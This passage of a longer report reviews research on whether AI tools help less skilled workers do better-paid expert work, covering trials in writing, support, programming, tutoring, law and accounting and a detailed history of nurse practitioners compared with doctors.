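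The economist David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) is more encouraging. Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce between 1980 and 2012. Pay grew especially fast in jobs that required both social and mathematical skill. Deming argues that this is because socially skilled people waste less effort when they work with others, so a team can give each member the tasks they do best.

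The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different things. Deming measured coordination, negotiation, persuasion and the ability to read other people, which managers and consultants use as much as nurses do. Research on the care penalty covers jobs that consist of caring for people. Deming also found that social skill raises pay most for people with strong cognitive skills. A registered nurse needs a license and has to understand drugs and vital signs as well as patients' fears. An aide may be just as good with patients but earn well under half as much.

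This is a serious problem for the remainder claim. If AI takes over the technical half of nursing, nurses lose the technical skill that makes their social skill pay, and their work becomes more like an aide's. Relational skill would then have to become scarce enough to earn a premium on its own, which is possible. Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, worries that young people are losing this skill, since their time with friends fell from about 12 hours a week in 2003 to about five in 2024. But employers rarely pay much for skills they can't observe, and they can't easily test for relational skill or see its results.

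Pugh found professionals who earn well by giving clients long, unhurried sessions, but as Thomé notes, they serve only the most affluent. Pugh fears that the poor will get machines, which companies will sell as better than nothing, while the rich keep human professionals. Serving the rich would support a small number of very good jobs. Care for everyone else depends heavily on public programs such as Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, which pays for much of the country's home care. Legislators therefore partly decide whether an aide earns more than $17 an hour, however much her clients value her.

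## The thesis in law, teaching, office work and the trades

Autor argues that AI could help people take on work that doctors, lawyers, professors and software engineers do now. As "proof-of-concept" evidence, he cites three early studies of office work and programming in which weaker or less experienced workers seemed to gain the most.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields and let a random half use ChatGPT. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm that gave them an AI assistant at different times. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) paid 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and randomly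 assigned about half of them to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types.

| | Professional writing | Customer support | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | ChatGPT | Assistant built on GPT-3 | GitHub Copilot |
| Average effect | 40% less time, 18% better quality | 15% more problems solved per hour | 56% less time |
| Effect on less skilled or less experienced workers | Largest gains in quality | 30% more problems solved per hour | Possibly more time saved |

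The least effective writers who used ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer who didn't. Autor argues that they still used their own judgment to produce the final text. But in an earlier working paper version of the study, about two-thirds of ChatGPT users said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Weak and strong writers may therefore have produced similar work partly because ChatGPT wrote it for both.

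The support agents seem to have learned more. The AI assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could edit or ignore. New agents who had used it for two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

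The programming result is the least certain. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, but the data are consistent with a saving of anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. The time saved fell by about eight minutes with each extra year of experience, though this could be due to chance. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

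The models in all three studies date from 2022 or earlier. Today's coding systems can write such a server without a programmer, so we can learn little from the experiment about what a beginner adds now.

### When stronger workers gain more

Later results are more mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more. But a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones, with little sign of a benefit for beginners. The experiments isolate the tool's effect better, because developers in the larger study chose whether to use AI. The tools may also have changed. When AI writes a whole section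 of a program instead of a line, the user's ability to judge the code matters more.

The clearest example of AI widening a gap comes from small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some entrepreneurs a business adviser powered by GPT-4. On average, it had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well did just over 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference in results came from which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

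This resembles what happened in Nigeria, where health workers followed the AI's bad advice almost as often as its good advice. A support agent can usually send a suggested reply and see at once whether the customer is satisfied. A shopkeeper given six suggestions has to know which one suits the shop, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right. Expert work in law or medicine is often more like the shopkeeper's choice.

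AI can also favor stronger workers by taking away the easy cases. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment at a telemarketing company with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. A chatbot handled the routine first part of the sale and screened out people who weren't interested. The remaining customers were harder to deal with. Less skilled agents slowed down, while skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster. A law firm that let AI answer all the simple questions might likewise leave its paralegals with only the questions they find hardest.

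Weaker workers may gain more in some jobs simply because they use the AI tool more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the fifth of support agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings had a usage rate of 39.3 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for the top fifth.

Skill at using AI may also differ from skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. The ability to get useful answers out of the model and check them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Workers may therefore need training in using AI as well as the foundation in their field that Autor argues for. The gap between skilled and unskilled AI users was smaller when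 the researchers also gave participants diagrams of how the subject's concepts fit together, so employers may be able to narrow it.

### A smaller gap or a better job

Most of these studies compare people who already do the same job. If a new support agent with AI performs like a veteran, the gap between them has narrowed, but both are still support agents. The upgrading claim requires a worker with AI to do the work of a better-paid occupation well enough to be hired for it. AI could bring every paralegal in a firm up to the level of its best without making any of them able to advise a client.

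A smaller gap between beginners and experienced workers within a job doesn't necessarily lead to better pay, though people often treat the first as evidence for the second. Employers pay experienced workers more partly because beginners can't match them. If beginners can catch up in two months, experience is worth less, and beginners' pay may not rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data don't show what happened to wages, the number of workers the firm needed or the kind of people it hired. They also note that the firm could respond by hiring more beginners or by looking for AI that replaces agents altogether.

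Studies inside firms also can't show what AI would do for people those firms would never have hired, because a firm hires people with similar qualifications for a given job. To avoid this limitation, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and gave them all the same task. About half had a high school diploma but had completed less than half of a college or technical degree, and the rest had more education. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, read a report with a chart and a table, and wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

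Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the difference was 0.14, so the tool closed about three-quarters of the gap. By the same figures, the less educated group with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the more educated group without it, which matters more for the thesis. An employer with this kind of work could hire people with less schooling, give them AI and get better answers than it used to get from more educated people without AI.

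Even if everyone has AI, a degree still brings a small advantage. The task also required no knowledge of any particular industry, whereas much of what lawyers and accountants know is specific to their fields. Participants who relied heavily on AI tended to write good answers even if they put in little time or effort. If that holds at work, employers may see no reason to pay more for the people who write such answers, which would weaken the upgrading claim. When the researchers took AI away and asked about the same problem, the less educated participants who had used it did slightly better than those who had not. But they again trailed the more educated group, by 0.2 standard deviations.

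In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether AI lets people do another occupation's work. They studied IG, a British financial technology company whose web analysts regularly write articles for its website. The researchers asked web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists to outline an article and then write it, and gave some people in each group AI tools built for the company.

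Without AI, the analysts wrote much better outlines than the others. When all three groups used AI, the researchers could detect no difference between their outlines. Marketing specialists with AI also wrote articles about as good as the analysts', but data scientists and software developers did not. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that the technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They cut phrases that would have appealed to customers, shortened articles that needed to be long to rank well in search engines, and removed invitations to sign up. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

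These technology specialists were highly skilled and good at using AI, but they lacked knowledge of the field, which fits Autor's claim about foundations. On this evidence, AI would be more likely to help a paralegal than a nurse do a lawyer's work. But according to *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, only 78 employees took part. An even split between three occupations, with and without AI, would put 13 people in each group, too few to establish that the marketing specialists matched the analysts. They were also moving sideways into an unfamiliar kind of writing rather than up to a more senior job. The Indian trial that compares nurses using AI with doctors tests the thesis more directly.

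### Teaching

Tutoring offers some of the best evidence that AI can pass on expert judgment while people work. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to 1,013 American students aged roughly 8 to 12, most of them from low-income families. The researchers had recorded experienced teachers explaining how they respond to pupils' mistakes, and used these explanations to instruct an AI model. Tutors with the tool could press a button during a lesson to see three possible replies, then edit one, ask for another or ignore them all.

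At the end of a lesson, students took a short test that they had to pass before moving on. They passed in 62 percent of lessons when the tutor didn't have the tool and 66 percent when the tutor did. For the lowest-rated tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56 to 65 percent, about the same as for the highest-rated tutors without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, whereas coaching a teacher can cost several thousand dollars.

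Tutors with the tool asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less empty praise. The tool probably had a larger effect in the lessons where tutors used it. The researchers estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used it in roughly three lessons out of ten. Some tutors told the researchers that the tool's suggestions were "too smart" and that they had to simplify them for the child.

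The longer-term benefit is less clear. End-of-year test scores didn't improve detectably, though the trial lasted only seven weeks and students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate the effect over a full year at 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small. Students didn't rate tutors with the tool any higher, and were no more likely to feel that their tutor cared about how well they did.

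In a later trial, AI did more of the teaching. Google DeepMind and the British education company Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 secondary school students in 2025. A human tutor checked each message before the student saw it, and approved about three-quarters of them with little or no change. In this small trial, students with the supervised AI were more likely to solve the next new problem (66 percent) than students with a human tutor alone (61 percent). If tutors mostly approve messages, one tutor can probably supervise many students at once, and the job depends less on knowing how to teach.

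Neither trial turned tutors into schoolteachers. Tutors in the US don't need a license, but public school teachers usually need a bachelor's degree, a training program and a state certificate. They also have to manage a room of 25 children, and a chat tool for one student doesn't help with that. Most districts pay teachers according to their degrees and years of service, so teachers wouldn't get a raise just because a tool made them better at the job. For tutors, money can be a bigger problem than certificates. FEV Tutor, the company in the Tutor CoPilot trial, abruptly closed in January 2025.

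Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop a tool for teachers that would use short quizzes and classroom information to identify what each child is struggling with, then suggest how to group the class and what to teach each group. They think it would work better with more adults in the room to lead the groups, which could create jobs for tutors and teaching aides. But a school short of money could just as easily use it to manage larger classes. The tool doesn't exist yet, but they plan to test it in an Indian state first, then in Kenya and Nigeria.

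### Law

Law has a much stricter barrier. Almost everywhere in the US, a person needs a law license to give clients legal advice. A paralegal can research a case and draft documents under a lawyer's supervision, but can't tell a tenant whether to accept a landlord's offer. AI may help the paralegal work out whether the tenant should accept, but the paralegal still can't lawfully give that advice.

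Experiments in law have mainly tested lawyers and law students. In 2023, Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz compared law students' exam answers with and without GPT-4. Students near the bottom of the class improved greatly, while those at the top did worse. The patent lawyers in Google's trial also wrote better drafts with AI. Both results concern gaps within the profession, so to test the upgrading claim, researchers would have to give paralegals AI and compare their advice with that of lawyers on the same clients' problems.

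Examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether an invention is new, have also taken up AI. They could once spend a full day going through thousands of documents for a single application. The office began adding AI to its search software in 2021, and by June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used it. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively consider this good for examiners, because it lets them spend more of their time on judgment. But they accept that if examiners only do the same work faster, the office may need fewer of them.

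A few states have licensed a role between paralegal and lawyer, much like the nurse practitioner's role between nurse and doctor. Since 2021, Arizona has licensed "legal paraprofessionals," who can advise clients and represent them in court without a lawyer's supervision. They can handle family cases, smaller civil disputes, administrative hearings and criminal charges that carry no risk of jail. Utah's "licensed paralegal practitioners," who began work in 2019, can advise on family matters, evictions and debt collection. At first they couldn't argue for their clients in court. Colorado and Oregon have since set up similar licenses.

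Very few people hold these licenses. By the mid-2020s, Utah had a few dozen license holders and Arizona had on the order of a hundred, while the US had about 1.3 million lawyers. Washington State, which started the first such program, decided in 2020 to stop admitting new candidates, citing the program's cost and a lack of interest. It had fewer than 50 active license holders at the time. Candidates generally have to pass examinations and have a relevant degree or years of experience, and the clients they can then serve often can't pay much.

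AI could make such a license more attractive by letting one person handle more cases. In about three-quarters of the civil cases that the National Center for State Courts studied in 2015, at least one side had no lawyer. As in a rural area with no doctor, lower prices might bring in many clients who now go without advice, and lawyers would lose little of their existing business.

Some of those clients might ask a chatbot directly instead of paying a paraprofessional. But in the British experiment on medical questions, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one, and a tenant facing eviction may not know which details of a lease matter either. A paraprofessional would know what to ask and, in Arizona, could also go to the hearing.

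### Accounting and the skilled trades

In accounting, the law leaves much more room to move up. In most of the country, nobody needs a license to keep a company's books, prepare tax returns for pay or advise a business on its finances. If AI made a bookkeeper good enough to advise clients, the bookkeeper could usually start right away. Only certified public accountants can sign certain audits, and most states long required them to have about five years of college. Many states have recently added a route with a four-year degree and more work experience.

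The evidence so far shows accountants doing more of their existing work. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied the records of 79 small and medium-sized firms in 2025. Accountants who used AI spent about 8.5 percent less of their time on routine data entry and more on tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. They also finished the monthly accounts about a week sooner. Early adopters may already have been better organized, so AI may not explain all of the difference. The change resembles what happened to accounting clerks, whose pay rose after 1980 while their numbers fell.

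There is little evidence on the skilled trades beyond what companies report. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a tool from the French company Schneider Electric that helps electricians and engineers find faults in electrical equipment. A worker can upload a photograph of the hardware, and the tool compares it with a large collection of past problems and suggests what to try next. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for these workers and therefore their pay, but they have no wage data. They also acknowledge that it could bring in more competition.

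The one result they cite is for the more educated group, engineers with graduate degrees, who used to review a factory's sensor data and write maintenance reports by hand. With the tool, the engineers reportedly do this in half the time. That doesn't show that an electrician can now do the engineer's job, although a tool that drafts the report would be a step toward it. Becoming an electrician also remains hard, because most states require a license that usually takes about four years of apprenticeship. An office worker who lost a job to AI would still need those years of training, even with a better tool.

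Two of the paper's examples involve jobs with much lower barriers to entry. A social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities gives its cleaners an AI assistant that explains tasks such as removing a grease stain and checks the finished work by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues see this as potentially good for workers, but they guess that the technology differs little from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. In China, a delivery company added a tool that converts speech to text and text to speech so that drivers with hearing impairments could phone customers. These drivers' ratings had been lower than other drivers', but they caught up, and the drivers went on to outperform the others. The tool was an unusually clear success, but it made people better at a job they already had.

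The paper's best example of a move into better work is hypothetical. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a training tool that would let aircraft mechanics practice on simulated spacecraft and then guide them on the job. Few people maintain spacecraft yet, so the mechanics could move up without taking work from others. But aircraft mechanics in the US are already certified, and their median pay of $79,000 is well above the national median.

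## How nurse practitioners gained the right to diagnose

Since the 1960s, US nurse practitioners (NPs) have taken on diagnosis, testing and prescribing, which used to be doctors' work. This is the kind of move the upgrading claim describes, but it happened without AI. No other mid-level profession has taken over expert decisions on this scale, so the history of NPs is the best available test of whether such a change can work for both workers and patients.

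### A shortage and a new occupation

Doctors' control over diagnosis was fairly recent. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) traces it to the early twentieth century, when American medicine standardized its training and licensing around science and shut out many other practitioners. After a critical report on medical education in 1910, more than half of the country's medical schools closed or merged. Nursing developed separately. Its first American schools opened in the 1870s, mainly to supply hospitals with women who would keep them clean.

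By the early 1960s, more doctors were specializing, and patients had trouble finding one to treat ordinary complaints. Autor writes that a group of nurses and doctors noticed this shortage and thought hospitals and clinics were wasting registered nurses' skills. In 1965, the nurse Loretta Ford and the pediatrician Henry Silver started the first program to train nurse practitioners, at the University of Colorado. It taught nurses to examine children, treat common illnesses and recognize when a child needed a doctor. That same year, Congress created Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, and Medicaid. Millions more people could now pay for care, and federal money helped train people to provide it.

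Graduates of the new courses had to show employers they were competent, and they needed legal permission to use what they had learned. Nursing organizations began certifying NPs by examination in the 1970s. Legal permission took longer because each state decides who may diagnose and prescribe. Idaho was the first to change its law, in 1971. Georgia was the last state to let NPs write prescriptions, in 2006. Over the same decades, the short courses grew into graduate degrees.

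The American Medical Association (AMA), the main lobbying group for US doctors, fought many of these changes and still opposes letting NPs work without a doctor's oversight. It argues that this could endanger patients and raise costs, according to *Working Paper Claims Nurse Practitioners Have Lower Productivity Than Physicians*. The safety argument is based on training, which lasts about twice as long for doctors. The cost argument is that although NPs earn less, a clinician who is unsure of a diagnosis may order more tests and call in more specialists, which could cost more than the lower salary saves. Doctors also have their own incomes to protect. Chan and Chen point out that a profession's high pay may reflect better work, or its success in keeping competitors out. The AMA's financial interest doesn't make its arguments wrong, and researchers have tested both of them.

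Technology played a smaller part. Autor cites a 2012 study in which electronic records gave NPs more complete information about their patients more quickly and helped them communicate with other clinicians. But NPs had been diagnosing patients for decades before most clinics had such records, so they can't have been essential.

### How many there are and what they earn

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gives these figures for May 2025. They leave out the self-employed, including many doctors who own their practices.

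| | Jobs | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3,379,720 | $101,420 |
| Nurse practitioners | 323,040 | $137,300 |
| Physicians | 754,760 | $277,260 |

An average NP therefore earns about 35 percent more than a registered nurse and half as much as a doctor. The number of NPs also rose by 53 percent in the five years after May 2020, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 211,280 of them, earning $114,510 on average.

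NPs' pay rose by 20 percent over those years, but consumer prices rose by about 25 percent. Registered nurses' average pay rose by about 27 percent, from roughly $80,000. The pandemic made hospital nurses scarce, which probably explains some of the difference. But one would also expect NPs' pay advantage over registered nurses to shrink when many more people qualify as NPs. In the year to May 2025, NPs' average pay in hospitals rose by 4.3 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for registered nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NP, PA and RN compensation in 2025*.

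Forecasts of growth disagree. NPs rank first in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* (2026), with projected growth of 41 percent between 2025 and 2035, or about 3.5 percent a year. Columbia University School of Nursing's *New Research Reveals Nurse Practitioner Workforce Growth Outpaces Projections* (2026) describes a study that forecasts 11 percent a year until 2030. The bureau projects the number of jobs, while the Columbia study estimates how many people will enter the profession. If both were right, NPs would soon be competing for too few jobs, and their pay would suffer.

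*The Rise of Healthcare Jobs* (Gottlieb, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) uses census data to cover a longer period. It groups NPs with physician assistants, nurse anesthetists and nurse midwives as "midlevels." Midlevel employment grew by 6.7 percent a year between 2010 and 2022, and earnings grew by 0.9 percent a year after inflation. Nurses' earnings grew by 1.4 percent a year, but that figure covers 1980 to 2022, so the two rates don't show that nurses did better. An earlier version of the paper (Gottlieb, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison of both groups from 2010 to 2022. Its nurse category is mostly registered nurses but includes licensed practical nurses, who have about a year of training.

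| Change from 2010 to 2022 | Employment | Average earnings after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +11% | −0.5% |
| Midlevels | +122% | +11.5% |
| Nurses | +21% | −2.0% |
| Aides | +16% | +4.9% |

Midlevels' earnings rose even as their number more than doubled, from 227,000 to 505,000, so demand for them must have grown faster than supply. Doctors' earnings barely changed, so there is little sign of the fall that Autor and Thompson consider possible. But doctors might have earned more without competition from midlevels.

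Gottlieb and colleagues see health care as an exception to the decline of middle-class work. The average health care worker earned 4 percent less than workers in other industries in 1980 but 14 percent more by 2022. Pay grew especially fast in the middle and upper middle of the scale. More education explains only about an eighth of the growth in nurses' and aides' earnings.

However, few of these jobs replaced the factory jobs that the old middle class had lost. Across the country, places gained about 11 health care jobs for every 100 manufacturing jobs they lost, hardly more than the industry's size would suggest. In data up to 2011, women gained about 30 health care jobs for every 100 manufacturing jobs they lost, while men gained about 3. More jobs like the NP's would therefore probably not help many men who once worked in factories, unless more of them became willing and able to train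 as nurses.

### What state law allows

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners sorts states into three categories by how freely NPs may work. Suppose an NP suspects that a patient has diabetes. In a full practice state, she can order the blood test, make the diagnosis and prescribe insulin on her own authority. In a reduced practice state, she needs a standing agreement with a doctor for at least one of these steps, often the prescription, or can do it only in certain settings. In a restricted practice state, a doctor must supervise her, delegate the work to her or manage her as part of a team throughout her career. The supervising doctor may work in another town and never meet the patient, so care may differ less between states than the laws do.

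By 2022, 30 states let NPs practice without a doctor's supervision, according to *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026). Other counts are lower. Chan and Chen cite the association's figures for 2021, when about half the states had not granted full practice authority. Counts can differ partly because some states let NPs practice independently only after a few years of supervised work.

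Gottlieb and colleagues used private insurance claims to test whether looser laws explain the growth in NPs' work. They compared NPs' share of patient visits before and after 11 states loosened their laws between 2003 and 2017 with the trend elsewhere. They adjusted for patients' age, sex and whether they lived in a rural area. The looser laws explained only 4.83 percent of the growth in NPs' share of claims in those states. The national figure was lower, at 0.41 percent, because most states didn't change their laws in those years.

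The law still matters. By 2003 NPs could already diagnose patients across the country and prescribe in nearly every state, usually with some involvement from a doctor, so the study measures what happens when a state frees an established profession from supervision. A registered nurse who wanted to diagnose patients with AI would not already have that permission. Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure, because clinics can sometimes bill an NP's work under a doctor's name. If some clinics stopped doing this after the law changed, NPs' share of claims would rise without their doing more work, and even 4.83 percent would be too high.

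Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022) found in *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* that employers advertised more jobs for NPs after states stopped requiring a doctor's oversight. NPs' earnings also rose, but their employment rose only mildly. One likely reason is that training a new NP takes much longer than changing the law, which a legislature can do in a year.

Looser laws may also help patients even if they have little effect on NPs' share of all visits. The research that Chan and Chen review is mixed. In 2018 Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova found that people used more care after their states granted NPs independence, with some evidence that the care improved. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell found better access to mental health care and better mental health. But an earlier study by Kevin Stange found that a larger supply of NPs had little effect on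 access or prices. Independence probably matters most where patients have few alternatives, and gains there may not show up in a national average.

### Why their numbers grew

Looser laws did little, so the main causes must lie elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the population aged and the supply of doctors didn't keep up. Gottlieb and colleagues show that the share of Americans aged 65 and over has risen much faster since 2005 than the number of doctors per person. Limits on entry to medicine keep the supply of doctors from responding quickly, and NPs can fill the gap sooner because they train for fewer years. New midlevels now outnumber new doctors, and NPs are often most common where doctors are scarce. In a study of Medicare data reported by Tradeoffs (2023), NPs and physician assistants saw 16 percent of clinic patients in 2014 and about a quarter by the end of the decade.

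The Columbia study suggests that many registered nurses go to graduate school to escape difficult working conditions, since NPs tend to have more predictable hours and more independence. Nursing schools have made this easier by offering more courses remotely. Some of the growth in the number of NPs may therefore be due to the difficulty of bedside nursing.

Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) also suggest that better diagnostic technology may have reduced the need for doctors with sophisticated diagnostic skills. If a test identifies the disease, a nurse or an NP can order the test and prescribe the treatment. That would be an early version of the upgrading claim about AI, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis and don't measure its importance.

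NPs have also spread well beyond the work the profession's founders had in mind. Only about a third worked in primary care between 2016 and 2021, roughly the same share as among doctors. Chan and Chen suggest that some of the pressures that drew doctors into specialties are now drawing NPs too. An AI tool that lets more nurses diagnose could have the same result, because nurses who could use that skill in a rural clinic might prefer to use it in a city cardiology practice.

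### Trials comparing nurses with doctors

For ordinary primary care, the evidence contradicts the AMA's warning about safety. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 randomized trials, nearly all in rich countries, that compared nurses doing doctors' work with doctors. The nurses treated new complaints, including urgent ones, or followed patients with long-term conditions such as diabetes.

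Nurses' patients did about as well as doctors' patients on most measures, with slightly better blood pressure and slightly higher satisfaction. In the trials that recorded deaths, about 4.8 in every 1,000 of the nurses' patients died, compared with 6.3 in every 1,000 of the doctors' patients. That difference could be due to chance, as the data fit anything from 43 percent fewer deaths among the nurses' patients to 3 percent more. The nurses ordered about as many tests and wrote about as many prescriptions as the doctors, but they spent longer with each patient. The trials measured costs too differently for Laurant and colleagues to draw a conclusion about them.

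Hospital trials have had similar results. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, describes one such review in *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care*. The review covered 82 randomized studies with over 28,000 patients in 20 countries and found little or no difference between nurse-led and doctor-led care in deaths, safety or quality of life. Nurses may have done better in diabetes control and cancer follow-up, while doctors did slightly better in a few sexual health and abortion follow-up services. Nurse-led care cost less in 17 studies and more in nine.

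These trials are good evidence for well-organized nursing services, but they don't show that a nurse can replace a doctor in every situation. In many of the primary care trials, nurses could ask a doctor for advice. Some of the hospital nurses worked under supervision or followed detailed protocols, and some patients saw a nurse sooner or more often than they would have seen a doctor. The trials therefore can't show how much of the result came from the nurses' own judgment.

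### Veterans' emergency departments

Chan and Chen studied nurse practitioners (NPs) who worked with less support and treated a wider range of patients. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US government's hospitals for veterans, let its NPs work without a doctor's supervision, even where state law required it. Chan and Chen examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

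At first glance, the NPs did better. Their patients' visits lasted an average of 120 minutes, compared with 175 minutes for doctors' patients, and cost less. But the departments were giving NPs the younger and healthier patients. To make a fairer comparison, Chan and Chen used the fact that departments set their staff schedules months ahead. On some days more NPs happened to be working than on others, so a patient who came in was more likely to see one. Patients who arrived on those days were no healthier or sicker than patients who came at similar times on other days. The effect of seeing an NP is then

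effect = (change in the average outcome) / (change in the share of patients who see an NP)

where both changes are for one more NP on duty. Suppose that an extra NP moves 20 of every 100 patients from doctors to NPs, and that the average visit for all 100 becomes 3.6 minutes longer. Those 20 patients must account for the whole increase, so seeing an NP lengthened each of their visits by 3.6 / 0.2 = 18 minutes. These inputs are invented, but 18 minutes, or 11 percent, is what Chan and Chen found.

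NPs also raised the cost of a visit by 7 percent, or $66. Their patients were 20 percent more likely to be hospitalized in the next 30 days for a condition that good earlier care can usually keep under control, or one extra stay for every 400 patients. Death rates did not clearly differ, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase or a somewhat larger decrease.

The NPs seem to have been less certain of their diagnoses. They ordered more X-rays and CT scans and asked specialists for advice more often. They also prescribed more antibiotics and fewer opioids. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because an untreated infection can kill and an unnecessary opioid can start an addiction. But the NPs' patients still came back with infections more often than the doctors' did, which suggests some of the antibiotics went to the wrong people.

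Compared with doctors, NPs raised the cost of a visit by 7 percent in fairly uncomplicated cases and by 25 percent in the most severe ones. The difference in visit length was about half as large when both the NP and the doctor had seen about 100 more patients with the same condition, but the difference in preventable hospitalizations didn't shrink.

These results support the AMA's argument about cost, at least for emergency care. Chan and Chen calculate that if NPs saw a quarter of the VHA's emergency patients, spending on things other than wages would rise by $197 million a year. NPs' lower pay would offset only about $68 million of that. But if NPs saw the least complicated quarter of patients, the net cost would be about a fifth as large. The AMA has publicized the longer visits in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding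 Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* quotes a critic who wants hospitals to focus on teamwork between professions, which is reasonable but doesn't rebut the findings.

The two professions also overlap a great deal in performance. If an NP and a doctor are picked at random, the NP is the more productive 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the professions were equally good. Within each profession, someone at the 25th percentile of performance costs the VHA about $900,000 a year more than someone at the 75th, which is about three times the average difference between NPs and doctors. Yet doctors earn twice as much as NPs, and within each profession the better performers earn hardly any more than the others. Pay is therefore tied much more closely to the license than to performance, even though the license is a rough guide to how well someone will do the work.

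### Why the results differ

The studies most likely disagree because they covered different kinds of patients. Many of the trials covered routine visits and the management of known conditions, where a nurse can follow guidelines and check progress at the next appointment. Emergency departments treat everything from sprained ankles to heart attacks, and staff may have only one chance to catch a problem. Chan and Chen's results fit this explanation, because NPs came closest to doctors in the simpler cases.

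Support and time probably matter too. The nurses in the trials often had a doctor to turn to and could spend longer with each patient. The VHA's NPs could consult specialists but had full authority over their own cases. In a separate study of VHA primary care, Janet Currie and Jonathan Zhang found that NPs and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors. That study ended in February 2017, so nearly all the NPs in it were working before the VHA gave them independence.

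The trials may also have been too small to detect the kind of harm that Chan and Chen found. A rise in preventable hospitalizations from 1.25 to 1.5 percent matters across a large health system, but by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 70,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is more than twice the number in all 82 hospital studies combined. Some of the older trials compared fewer than ten nurses with fewer than ten doctors, so one unusually good nurse could change the result.

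On the other hand, Chan and Chen's main results come from 156 NPs in one unusual health system, whose patients are mostly older men. The results were similar in a wider sample of 491 NPs in 110 departments, which makes it less likely that a few weak NPs caused the gap. But the finding is about emergency care and shouldn't be used to judge an NP who manages blood pressure in a small town. Taken together, the evidence suggests that NPs can match doctors in routine care but on average do somewhat worse as cases become more complicated.

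### What carries over to AI

The emergency results suggest that AI would have to help NPs most with complicated patients. NPs sought that help from scans and specialists, which take time and money. A program that gives a sound second opinion might replace some of those consultations, and the tool in the Kenyan trials cost very little to run. If such a tool brought NPs' results in complicated cases up to doctors' level, the AMA's arguments would be much weaker.

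But an NP would still have to recognize when the program was wrong, which the health workers in Nigeria often failed to do. NPs have far more training and would probably do better, though none of the studies here tested NPs with AI. Doctors could use the same program, so both professions might improve without the gap between them closing.

What NPs earn now is a poor guide to what registered nurses would earn if software let them do the same work. Becoming an NP takes years, which limits how many people can compete for the job, and the software would remove that limit.

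Demand would also affect how well nurses with AI do. Nurse practitioners (NPs) prospered because millions of patients needed care that doctors weren't providing, but nurses with AI would enter a market that already has over 300,000 NPs.

NPs also had time to earn lawmakers' trust. It took 57 years to get from the first course in Colorado to independent practice in 30 states, which gave researchers time to compare NPs with doctors doing the same work. An NP's abilities change slowly enough that an exam taken at the start of a career remains a useful measure of them. What a nurse can safely do with AI may change with every new version, so a legislature that waited decades for evidence would be judging tools no longer in use.

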